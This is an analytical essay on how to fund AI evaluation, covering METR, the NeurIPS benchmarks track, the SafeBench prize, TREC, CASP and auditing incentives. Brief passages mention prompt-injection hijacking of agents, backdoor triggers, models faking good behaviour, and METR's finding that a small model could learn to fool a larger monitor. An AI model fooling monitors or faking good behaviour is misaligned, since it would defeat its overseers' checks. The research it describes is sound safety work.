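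The first two projects look like excellent value, but ten more might not each find as much, because the first person to inspect a system may find the obvious faults and leave only obscure ones. Companies could estimate how many faults remain by having two teams test the same system independently. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and ten faults are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's faults. If it was equally likely to find any fault, its 15 faults are about half of the total, so there are about 30. Together the teams have found 25, which leaves about five for a third team to find. If only three faults had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, with 68 still undiscovered, and a third team would be well worth paying for.

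Some faults are much harder to find than others, so both teams will tend to find the easy ones and the method will underestimate how many remain. Companies would also have to record how serious each fault was and whether they fixed it. Even so, we would learn more about the value of additional evaluation from a dozen such paired tests than from any total of staff or spending.

METR's accounts will provide another test of whether more money produces more evaluation. The answer is yes if its spending rises with its income over the next few years and each researcher continues to find as much. If most of the $71 million is still unspent in 2028, Barnes was right about the shortage of people, and donors should have paid for training instead.

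To compare evaluation with theory, donors would need the same information from theoretical groups. They could ask each organisation how many qualified applicants it turned away in the past year for lack of money, what it would have paid them, and where they went. If theoretical groups are rejecting good candidates who would cost $150,000 a year while evaluators cannot fill posts at $500,000, even a donor who thinks evaluation is more important might do more good by giving the next dollar to theory.

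## Whether publication credit and prizes draw researchers to evaluation

If researchers avoid evaluation because it earns them little credit, an inexpensive remedy is to give them more. A conference can create a track for papers about tests and data, and a charity can offer a prize for good ones. NeurIPS has run such a track since 2021, long enough to show whether researchers will write these papers. It is harder to tell whether the track caused the growth in their number, or whether the tests improved.

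### Why NeurIPS started the track

The track's founders blamed the shortage of papers on both fashion and the conference's own rules (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*). Tests on less familiar, real-world data were harder to publish than record scores on popular datasets. Reviewers also normally judged papers without knowing who had written them. That works for an algorithm, but the creators of a medical dataset may be unable to move it to an anonymous website. In a later talk, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren said that reviewers had previously rejected most of the good work for this reason alone.

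The founders of the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track thought it would be difficult to introduce new measures of influence, so they relied on one that hiring committees already understood, a NeurIPS paper. They let reviewers see authors' names and asked them to check how the authors had collected the data, whether it was biased and whether it would stay available. The track had separate proceedings in its first year. Its papers have appeared in the main NeurIPS proceedings since 2022, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*, so they look much like any other NeurIPS paper on a CV.

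Vanschoren reported in his talk that of 1,903 papers accepted at NeurIPS, four introduced new datasets and ten were about benchmarks, less than 1% altogether. This count most likely describes the 2020 conference, although his slide dates it to 2021. Analytics India Magazine reports that NeurIPS accepted 2,344 papers in 2021, and the founders had already given nearly the same figures, "less than 5" and "about 10" a year, before reviewers chose the 2021 papers. The count covers only papers mainly about data or benchmarking, so it leaves out datasets that researchers released along with a new method.

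### How quickly the papers came

Vanschoren and Yeung reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* that the track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174. The number accepted is 12 times the 14 in the earlier count, but the track cannot have inspired most of these papers. Its two deadlines were in June and August of the year the founders announced it, and a good dataset often takes longer than that to build. Many authors must have already had the work under way or had it rejected elsewhere, so at first the track mostly gave existing work a place to be published.

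Later growth is better evidence that the track attracted new work. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives 987 submissions for 2023, 1,820 for 2024 and 1,995 for 2025. A later NeurIPS post overstates the growth by saying submissions doubled every year through 2024. They took two years to double, from 484 in 2021 to 987 in 2023, and then nearly doubled in 2024.

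The whole conference grew too, with submissions to the main programme rising from 9,122 in 2021 to 21,575 in 2025, about 2.4 times as many. If the track had grown at the same rate, it would have received about 1,145 papers in 2025, so the conference's growth does not explain roughly 850 of the 1,995 it received. The track itself accounts for at most those 850, because interest in testing language models would have raised the number anyway.

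Papers were also more likely to be accepted in the new track at first. It took 36% of submissions in 2021, compared with 26% in the main programme. By 2024 the rates were nearly equal, at 25.3% and 25.8%. Submissions then rose by only 10% in 2025, after authors had seen the lower rate and NeurIPS had tightened its rules on data. The track's chairs took the slower growth as a sign that the track was becoming established, but growth may instead have slowed because some authors found it was no longer an easier way into the conference.

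### From datasets to evaluation

More than half of the papers the track accepted in 2021 introduced datasets without a benchmark, 20% introduced only benchmarks, and 25% introduced both. A dataset may be useful only for training models, so the track's totals overstate how much evaluation it published, especially in the early years. By 2025, 84% of accepted papers introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or other evaluation. At most 16% did something other than add a dataset, such as checking or correcting an existing one.

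For 2026 the organisers renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets Track. NeurIPS (2026) now counts auditing, red-teaming and studies of users as evaluation, and it invites authors to reproduce earlier evaluations, refine existing ones and report negative results. A paper no longer has to introduce a new model or beat an earlier result. In principle, a doctoral student could submit a repaired version of an old jailbreak benchmark.

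Some authors surveyed after the 2025 decisions complained that reviewers still cared more about new methods than about real-world impact, even in a track whose founders had set out to escape that preference. The chairs have also said that reviewers tend to give similar, fairly high scores to papers of very different value, because a dataset is seldom "technically incorrect" in the way that a proof can be. In 2025 the chairs asked senior reviewers to rank the papers they oversaw and to explain the merits of any that scored below the track's average of 4.25.

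The change of scope will also make future submission counts harder to interpret. The organisers expect the renamed track to suit some papers that would previously have gone to the main programme. If submissions to the track jump in 2026, part of the increase will come from these papers.

### Whether the tests improved or lasted

The founders wanted better tests as well as more of them, and made authors responsible for maintaining what they published. Vanschoren later acknowledged that quite a few of the datasets and benchmarks were no longer accessible, often because authors had given too little attention to hosting and maintenance. Authors get credit when the conference accepts their paper, and they keep it even if the data later disappears.

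NeurIPS responded with rules. According to Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, it encouraged authors in 2024 to describe their data in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format, but many found this burdensome. In 2025 it required Croissant, and required authors to put their data on an established site or another that would keep it available. More than 80% of accepted papers used one of four large sites. For 2026, it also made anonymous review the default, except for datasets that cannot be anonymised, and asked authors to fill in fields on responsible use (NeurIPS, 2026). Very few had done so voluntarily the year before. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, warned that reviewers would see a flag on submissions that left these fields out.

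These rules should keep more data online, but they don't require anyone to correct errors in it, such as a wrong answer key. Reviewing is also uneven. Of 155 reviewers who answered a survey in 2025, 77% said the datasets were easy to access, but 11% had judged the paper without inspecting the data at all. Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, so the share among all reviewers could be quite different. Of the 851 authors who responded, 58% thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough.

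Another sign of whether a test lasts is whether AI developers use it. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. It consists of problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils, so it did not depend on a researcher wanting credit for writing an AI test.

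Nearly 72% of the benchmarks were no more than three years old, but the older ones may have become too easy for newer models. Some benchmarks suit only one kind of model, so being used by only one developer does not mean they failed. Baack and colleagues studied a single year and did not separate benchmarks from the NeurIPS track from the rest, so their results cannot show whether benchmarks fell out of use faster after 2021 or whether those from the track did better than others.

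Their evidence on correcting mistakes is more telling. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. More than 60% of the mentions of that exam in the 2025 announcements came after this report. Developers evidently lost little by continuing to advertise scores on a test with known errors, so its creators have little reason to fix them and other researchers have little reason to look for more.

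Developers increasingly write the tests as well. They had created 36 of the 231 benchmarks wholly or partly themselves, and more than half of those dated from 2025. Across all the benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39% in universities. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33%. A company employee may build a benchmark because an employer wants a favourable comparison, whether or not a conference paper results, so academic credit can explain only part of the recent supply.

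None of the benchmarks in these announcements dealt with safety or bias. Developers usually report such tests in the longer documents that accompany a model, and Baack and colleagues deliberately left those documents out. Their study therefore shows which tests developers advertise but gives little evidence about which ones evaluators rely on to find dangers.

There is even less evidence on citations and careers. The track's organisers acknowledge that they have no shared way to assess the impact of a dataset or benchmark, and have suggested asking authors to demonstrate it in their papers. They have published paper counts and opinion surveys, but not what happened to the people who wrote the papers. Someone could start with the 174 papers from 2021 and check how many of the datasets still load, how many have had errors corrected, who used them in the past year, and whether their authors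 went on to build more tests.

### A prize for safety benchmarks

A prize can reward work that a conference might overlook, and its rules can explicitly favour safety. In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a competition for benchmarks that measure or help reduce risks from AI. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, provided the $250,000 in prize money. Entries were open until February 2025. Each benchmark had to distinguish safety clearly from general capability, so that a model could not score better just by being more powerful. Entrants had to make their code and data public unless the subject was too dangerous.

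Nearly 100 teams or individuals entered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how much good progress on it would do and how easily others could measure that progress. Three entries won $50,000 each:

- Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking exercises.
- AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions in a web page or document can hijack an AI agent, using 97 tasks and more than 600 security test cases.
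- BackdoorLLM covers attacks that plant a secret trigger in a model.

Five others won $20,000 each. They covered attacks on real web software, jailbreaks that use images, models that fake good behaviour, models' knowledge of their own situation, and errors in biology lab instructions.

The winning benchmarks were useful, but the prize may not have caused anyone to build them. According to the Center's announcement, the American and British government testers and Anthropic had already used Cybench. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with ETH Zurich, had released it and presented it at NeurIPS in 2024, months before the judges announced their decision. Researchers could submit an existing paper if they had published it after the competition opened, so a team could write a benchmark for a conference and then enter it for the prize with little extra work.

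The money was also a weak incentive by itself. Divided among 100 entries, $250,000 is $2,500 each, less than the $3,000 that *Bounty* offered for a single ten-hour task. Anyone who built a whole benchmark for the average prize would have earned very little for the work. The publicity may have been worth more. Stanford's law school publicized the award to Cybench in *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. But an award that goes mostly to work already finished and in use adds to the credit that work already has.

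The Center could have rewarded upkeep by paying half of each award at once and the other half two years later, if the benchmark still ran, its authors had corrected reported errors and outside evaluators still found it informative. This would also have kept the Center from paying in full for a test that soon became too easy for models. But the delay might have discouraged students, who need the money and would probably have moved on by then.

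### What psychology changed

Psychologists had a similar problem with credit. Journals preferred striking positive results, so a careful study that found nothing, or that repeated an earlier one, was hard to publish. From 2013, some journals offered "registered reports". Researchers submit their question and methods before collecting data, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan.

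*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The paper's first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which might be more likely to fail, but the rate was still only about 50% among those that were original studies.

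Quality also seems to have improved, or at least not fallen. For *Initial Evidence of Research Quality of Registered Reports Compared with the Standard Publishing Model*, Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to assess 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers. The reviewers rated the registered reports clearly higher for rigour of methods and analysis, and about the same or slightly higher for novelty and creativity.

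In both comparisons, researchers chose the format themselves rather than being randomly assigned to it. Those who chose it may already have been more careful, or less sure of their hypotheses. Still, a gap of about 50 percentage points is hard to attribute entirely to such differences.

The NeurIPS track welcomes negative results, but its reviewers see the results before deciding whether to accept a paper, unlike reviewers of registered reports. The student with ten jailbreak defences to retest has to spend a year on the work before learning whether reviewers find the results interesting. With a registered report, she would know before running the tests that her paper would be published, even if nine of the ten defences worked. Evaluators could easily use registered reports for repeat studies, where they can specify the models, tests and scoring in advance. The format would suit exploratory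 red-teaming less well, because red-teamers often decide what to try next after seeing what just failed. It also wouldn't support maintenance after publication.

### How to separate credit from fashion

NeurIPS opened its track to everyone at once, so there is no control group of similar researchers without access to it. Meanwhile, language models became widely used products, governments set up testing institutes, and older benchmarks became too easy. These changes would have produced more evaluation papers even without the track.

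Researchers could allow for the general growth by comparing NeurIPS with similar conferences that had no such track. Suppose that evaluation papers rose from 100 to 300 at NeurIPS over three years, and from 100 to 200 at the others. General interest would seem to explain 100 of the 200 additional NeurIPS papers, and the track the other 100. But if 50 of the NeurIPS papers would have gone to the other conferences without the track, both groups would have reached 250, and the track would have added no papers overall. Researchers would therefore have to ask authors when they began each project and where they would otherwise have sent it.

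Measuring the effect on careers requires a different comparison, between authors whose papers narrowly got into the track and authors whose papers narrowly missed. The two groups should be similar in ability and interest in evaluation, and any rise in demand for evaluators would help both. NeurIPS already has the scores and rankings needed to identify them. Suppose that three years later 30% of the first group and 24% of the second have research jobs. Acceptance would then appear to raise the chance of having a research job by six percentage points. If the same comparison in the main programme showed a ten-point increase, an evaluation paper would still help its author's career less than a methods paper, even though both appear in the same proceedings.

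## Whether public and charitable funding builds lasting evaluation programmes

Conferences and prizes mostly reward people who have already built a test. A funder can do more by paying for the data, the scoring, and the staff who write new questions every year. American agencies began doing this for speech recognition in the 1980s and for text search in 1992, and biologists have run a similar contest since 1994. These programmes are old enough to show what the money bought and what happened when a funder left, while those that pay for AI safety evaluation are only a few years old.

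### How a shared task works

In a shared task, many groups submit results on a public test to a neutral organiser, who scores them all the same way. DARPA's speech competitions, which awarded the winner a grant, were an early example. The best-studied later example is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST, the American standards agency, has run since 1992 for people who build search systems.

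Before TREC, the largest test collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, so nobody could tell whether a method that worked on it would work on a real archive. Around 1990, DARPA asked Donna Harman, a researcher at NIST, to build a much bigger collection for one of its programmes. She suggested releasing it to everyone and holding a workshop to compare results. The first TREC collection had about 750,000 documents.

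About 25 groups took part in the first year. NIST gives every group the same documents and questions, and each group returns a list of the documents its system ranks as most relevant to each question. Nobody could read all 750,000 documents for every question, so NIST's assessors judge only those near the top of the groups' lists. If 25 groups each contribute their top 100, the assessors read at most 2,500 documents per question, and fewer when the lists overlap. The assessors judge the documents only after the groups have submitted their results, so no group can adjust its system to fit the judgments.

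NIST then scores every group the same way, and the groups meet to discuss which methods worked and which failed. Outsiders can read the papers about six months later. They can also use the documents, questions and judgements to test their own systems, which is why NIST says TREC reaches far more people than take part in it.

DARPA had offered speech researchers money, but TREC mostly offered data and a fair comparison. Groups paid to attend its workshop, where a place cost about $1,757 in 2009, including travel. They came because few of them could have afforded to build such a data collection themselves.

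### What TREC cost

NIST hired the research institute RTI International to assess whether TREC had been worth the money. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) puts the cost of running it from 1991 to 2009 at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars, or about $1.5 million a year. One sentence in the study gives $41.7 million, but the amounts listed for each funder add up to the lower figure. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) also give about $29 million.

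| Funder | Total, 1991–2009 | Years in which it paid |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | $11.2 million | Every year from 1994 except 1997 |
| Other government agencies, including the NSA and CIA | $10.1 million | Every year from 1998 |
| DARPA | $5.9 million | 1991–96, 1998–2002 and 2009 |
| Universities and other non-government bodies | $1.9 million | Every year except 1993 |

DARPA paid for almost all of TREC in its first three years and then twice stopped paying. TREC survived because other agencies had joined by then. From 2003 to 2008, when DARPA gave nothing, the intelligence agencies and others gave about $1 million a year. In 2009 they cut their contribution from $850,000 to $75,000, and NIST and DARPA made up most of the difference. Several of these funders had a reason to keep paying because they had large archives and wanted better systems to search them.

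### What TREC was worth

Rowe and colleagues first considered asking researchers how much time TREC had saved them. Researchers found this hard to answer, and some said that without TREC they would have worked on something else. So the team used contingent valuation, which means asking people directly what something is worth to them. Environmental economists use this method for things nobody sells, such as clean air.

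Each respondent saw a sum of money and had to say whether TREC had contributed at least that much value to their organisation's research. If they said yes, they saw a higher sum, and if they said no, a lower one. The sums came from this formula:

value shown = (M + N × R × V × P) × X

M is the yearly fee for joining a data-sharing consortium, about $200,000 for a company and $20,000 for a university. N is the number of search researchers in the organisation, and R is the share of them that the respondent could speak for. V is the yearly cost of one researcher, about $146,000, and X is the number of years the organisation had used TREC. P is a percentage, which started at 50% and went up or down with each answer.

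For a company with ten researchers, all known to the respondent, that had used TREC for five years, the first sum shown would be about $4.7 million. A respondent who thought this too high would next see $2.8 million, and one who agreed would see $6.1 million. Few people have a firm idea of what a set of documents has been worth to their employer, so the first number they see may influence their answer, a problem economists call starting-point bias. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge this but chose the method because the alternatives needed more respondents than they could count on.

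The survey drew 404 responses, and Rowe and colleagues used the 93 from people who said they worked for American organisations. Their answers implied benefits of $105 million. Rowe and colleagues then assumed that organisations that had not answered gained as much per dollar of research spending, which raised the total to $153 million. After discounting at 7% a year, they estimated that each dollar spent on TREC had produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits.

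The lower figure is more believable because it excludes any benefit to organisations that didn't answer. The team advertised the survey on TREC's mailing list and on one for search researchers, and they admit that many people probably replied because TREC had helped them. Those who didn't reply may well have gained less.

Even the lower figure depends on very few people. Companies accounted for $90 million of the $105 million, and only 28 respondents worked for companies. The companies' reported benefit rose from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, which suggests that one or two large firms had a big effect on the total. If one respondent at such a firm overstated the benefit, the estimate would be noticeably too high.

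The cost estimate may also be too low. Rowe and colleagues counted travel and registration fees, which came to less than $1 million over the whole period, but not the time researchers spent preparing their entries. They argue that the researchers would have spent that time on research anyway, and that some had probably allowed for it in their answers.

The estimate also assumes that nobody else would have set up something similar, although people the team interviewed thought another government might have done so eventually. Even if someone had started an equally good programme in 2000, TREC's earlier years would still have produced about $35 million in reported benefits for about $11 million in costs.

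TREC would have covered its costs even if respondents had overstated its value threefold. This is reasonable evidence that it was a good investment, though the exact return is little better than a guess. The researchers whom Rowe and colleagues surveyed credited TREC with 32% of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, which would have saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours of searching. The team left this benefit to the public out of the total because they considered the estimate too subjective.

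Other results are easier to check. Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran successive versions of search systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Their own system improved by 20 to 25% a year on the main task. A formula in a TREC paper by William Cooper, a retired Berkeley researcher, became the basis of Inktomi, an early web search engine.

TREC also seems to have helped careers. Of 61 academics in the survey, 84% thought taking part had improved their students' job prospects, and 67% thought it had led more people to study for a degree in the field. These are the opinions of teachers who liked TREC, but one employer also told the team he valued applicants with TREC experience because they knew how search systems worked in practice.

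The companies' answers are good evidence for the public-good argument. Together, the companies valued TREC at three times its total cost, yet government agencies paid about 94% of that cost. Each company could use the collection whether or not it had contributed, and none had built one like it.

### CASP and the end of its grant

Biologists used a similar design to test predictions of protein structure. A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape, and finding the shape by experiment can be slow and expensive. In 1994 John Moult and others started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out how well computers could predict the shape. Every two years, laboratories that are about to publish new structures let the organisers use them as test questions. The laboratories keep their results confidential until the predictors have finished, and the organisers offer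 them co-authorship of papers in return.

CASP can cheaply obtain answers that nobody can look up, because other grants have already paid for the experiments. The organisers need only persuade researchers to wait before publishing their results. They also don't have to maintain an old set of questions, because every contest has new ones.

CASP entrants get a result that rivals have to take seriously. When Google DeepMind entered AlphaFold in 2020, the independent scoring showed how far ahead it was. Moult recalled in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that he was astonished to see predictions "so close to the experimental limit". Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Very few entrants can hope for a Nobel Prize, but a test like CASP can bring its best performers great credit.

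The main public funder was the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its grant record, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows an award of $638,990 to the University of California, Davis, for fiscal year 2024. At that rate, a two-year contest costs about $1.3 million, not counting the entrants' own work or the experiments. The record lists the project's end date as 31 May 2025, and news reports that year warned that CASP might close because the grant had lapsed.

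The contest continued. The organisers opened registration for the next round on 31 March 2026 and planned to release test questions until the end of July, according to the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *17th Community Wide Experiment*. By early June, 269 groups had registered and 186 had submitted predictions, according to the center's *CASP17 in numbers*. The contest's website still named the health institute as its sponsor, but that line could have been left over from the old grant, so it doesn't prove that the institute renewed the grant.

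CASP therefore ran at least one contest after the grant period ended. That is encouraging, but the contest may have depended on savings, temporary money or staff without secure contracts. CASP, with three decades of loyal entrants, can also get through a bad year more easily than a new contest can.

CASP's organisers have also kept it from becoming too easy by adding problems that programs still solve poorly, such as predicting the shapes of RNA molecules and of proteins bound to them. In 2026 they dropped single proteins from the category that tests how well programs judge the accuracy of other people's predictions. Researchers have copied CASP's format for other contests, including ones in predicting how proteins interact and what they do, according to Bigler-Coyne, a science writer at the NIH institute that funded CASP. TREC has also led to independent evaluation programmes, some of which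 started as TREC tasks.

### How AI programmes differ

Most funders of AI evaluation have chosen other designs. The UK AI Security Institute relies mainly on its own staff to build and run tests of advanced models, but it also pays outsiders. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on making society more resilient to AI risks, with grants of up to £200,000 in the first round, and the institute offered bounties for new evaluations. In 2025 the government announced the £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support the commercial side of the field.

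Charities have funded both projects and organisations. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked in 2023 for benchmarks of how well AI agents perform realistic tasks. In 2025 it invited proposals for better tests of dangerous abilities, offering $200,000 to $5 million for each. The Audacious Project's donors instead gave about $17 million in 2024 to support METR as an organisation. Four AI companies and several charitable donors set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million. It gives grants to outside researchers.

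These designs differ most in what happens after someone has built a test. Suppose a university team gets $500,000 to build a benchmark in two years. It publishes the benchmark, the student who wrote most of the code takes a job elsewhere, and the money runs out. Someone then finds that 50 of its answers are wrong. Correcting them might take an expert two weeks, but it is no longer anyone's job. A bounty has the same weakness, since the builder's work ends when the funder accepts the task.

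An organisation with general funding can assign someone to repair its existing evaluations. In autumn 2025 METR was improving its existing tasks while building longer ones for more capable models. It was also repeating its earlier experiment on whether AI tools speed up programmers, with about 40 programmers instead of 16. A project grant would rarely pay for researchers to revisit a question they had apparently already answered.

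METR's other work in those three months shows how much general funding can cover. Its staff evaluated four newly released models, assessed the risks of a fifth before its release, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, and contributed to two standards for how evaluators should work and what companies should disclose. They also published MALT, a dataset of ways models misbehave during tests. The UK institute has used MALT to check how reliably automated monitors detect such behaviour, much as companies used TREC's collections without entering the contest.

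When an organisation uses general funding to design, run and score its own tests, outsiders may not discover for a long time that its methods are poor. Shared tasks such as TREC avoid this problem because dozens of groups work on the same questions every year, and each has a reason to complain if the scoring is unfair. Funders would have to pay someone to check METR's work as closely.

A shared task wouldn't suit every kind of safety evaluation. Companies enter CASP because they want to win, but no company wants its model ranked the most useful to a bioterrorist, and some might hold their models back to get a lower score. The format suits tests of defences much better, because developers want to show that theirs work.

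Automated monitors, which watch AI agents for dangerous behaviour, would be a good subject for a yearly evaluation. The organiser could collect new records of agents at work each year, some containing hidden misconduct, and score each monitor on how much it caught and how often it raised false alarms. The records would have to be new because a monitor that did well on last year's attacks might fail on this year's. METR found that even a fairly small model could learn to fool a monitor based on a much larger one when trained against it.

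### When governments should do the auditing themselves

A government that funds evaluation must also decide whether to employ the evaluators. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, looked at nine existing auditing systems for guidance. Eight were American and covered company accounts, aircraft, medical software, financial products, radio devices, and cybersecurity in nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the European Union's system for large online platforms.

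They rated each industry as high, medium or low on several factors. Where they had no direct measure, they used rough substitutes, such as counting Google News results to gauge public concern about an industry. Four of the factors made up "criticality": how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how hard it is to check a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is.

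Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in industries where failures are dangerous and there are only a few large companies. Government staff are heavily involved in checking aircraft and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, for example. Private auditors do most of the checking of radio devices and company accounts, where there are many more products or firms, the methods are standardised, and mistakes are less dangerous.

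Applying this to AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that governments be directly involved in testing for the most serious risks, especially when the tests require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit companies' management and security, and run standard benchmarks, under government supervision. The recommendation depends on how dangerous advanced AI is, which they treat as uncertain.

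They estimate that a government in a large jurisdiction such as the United States would need hundreds of staff. To get this number they took the staff of existing regulators and scaled it to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The results vary enormously:

| Regulator's field | Actual staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
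| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Stein and colleagues call these first, rough approximations. An industry's revenue is a poor guide to how much auditing it needs, because a company can double its sales of a model without giving auditors another model to test. Their direct estimate is more useful. They expect that investigating a single threat in depth could take up to a dozen auditors, so a government team studying ten threats at once might need 120.

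A more basic limit is that their study doesn't measure whether the audits prevented any harm. They describe how governments divide the work, and they assume that a division suited to an industry's risks will be effective. Governments may have taken over aircraft auditing because of a famous crash or a powerful agency, and private auditors might have done it just as well.

The cases suggest that public auditing need not be permanent. In several industries, including aviation and medical devices, officials learned from continued access to companies' information, wrote clearer guidelines, and could then leave more of the auditing to private firms. A government that started by hiring only private auditors might never learn enough to supervise them.

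### Slow, underpaid and politically exposed

Critics of public programmes expect them to react too slowly for a field in which tests become obsolete within months. TREC's record partly supports them. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, had written that TREC revitalised research on search. But he told Rowe and colleagues that it influenced web search less from the early 2000s because its collections had not kept up with those of the search companies. Some of its tasks also disappointed researchers. Of the survey respondents who had used the spam task, 44% called it not very important for their research.

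However, TREC could replace individual tasks without closing the whole programme, and respondents still rated its web task among the most valuable. Stein and colleagues suggest that government testers could gain some of this flexibility by approving a pool of outside experts in advance and calling on them when a new risk appears.

Low pay is a bigger problem for government testing than for shared tasks. CASP's entire grant for 2024 would pay the base salaries of fewer than two METR researchers at the midpoint of the range METR advertised in 2026. CASP could manage on so little because entrants did most of the work at their employers' expense. A government institute that tests unreleased models in secret can't rely on volunteers in the same way, so it has to compete with AI companies for staff.

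CASP also shows how insecure public funding can be. Despite decades of results, widespread support among scientists and a small budget, its future was in doubt when its grant ended. Government testers of AI work in a more contested field, and a new administration could easily close them or change what they test for.

Charities can change their minds too, and they don't have to explain themselves to voters. Having several funders protects a programme better than having the right kind of funder. TREC could continue without DARPA because NIST and the intelligence agencies also supported it, whereas CASP's trouble began when one grant ended. Several funders give less protection if they are all of the same kind. Four charities that follow the same advisers may all leave in the same year, and four AI companies may all cut their donations in a recession.

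### What would show that a programme lasts

How a programme copes with losing a major funder is much better evidence that it will last than its age, which is weak evidence because an old programme may never have faced a serious test. TREC survived such a loss in 2003. DARPA had paid more than a fifth of its costs the year before, but when DARPA stopped paying, total spending fell by only about 13%. CASP will have survived one too if its organisers hold another full contest in 2028 with secure funding.

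Donors could apply the same test hypothetically to AI evaluators, by asking what each would stop doing if its largest donor left tomorrow. Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year, gets $6 million of it from one donor and has $12 million in savings. If that donor left, the savings could replace the missing money for two years, which is probably long enough to find other donors. If the evaluator had only $2 million in savings, they would cover the gap for four months.

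The best evidence of whether project grants have lasting effects is whether the work they funded is still maintained and used after the money runs out. In 2028, someone could try to run every benchmark that the British government, Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Fund paid for in 2024 and 2025. They could also report an error in each benchmark to see whether anyone fixes it, and check whether anyone besides its developers had used it in the past year. If 30 of 100 benchmarks still worked and had users, and the average grant had been $300,000, each surviving benchmark would have cost $1 million.

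TREC cost about $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars. This paid for new questions, independent scoring and an annual meeting where researchers explained their failures to one another. A funder could compare another round of grants with a shared task like this at that price.

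## Whether findings depend on who pays the auditor

An evaluator with a secure income can still report what its funders want to hear. Critics worry most about "auditee pays" arrangements, in which a company chooses and pays its own auditor. A strict auditor may then lose the next contract to a lenient one. Bova's model of auditing assumed that leniency is more profitable. The best evidence of what happens under that condition comes from factories in western India.

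### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state, began requiring plants that could pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. The plants hired and paid the auditors. An auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the rules, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates.

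Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of samples and laboratory tests at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment they ran with the regulator to see whether different rules would help. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest continued under the old ones. Since only chance decided which plants got the new rules, any large difference that appeared later was probably due to the rules. They changed four things:

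- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the plant. In the first year it was 45,000 rupees, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit at the average plant.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
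- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers took the difference between the auditor's and the college's readings for each pollutant. They divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings so that they could combine pollutants measured in different units. They then averaged these scaled differences separately for water and air pollutants, and averaged the two results.

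Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors there had often been wrong, mostly in the plants' favour. They reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

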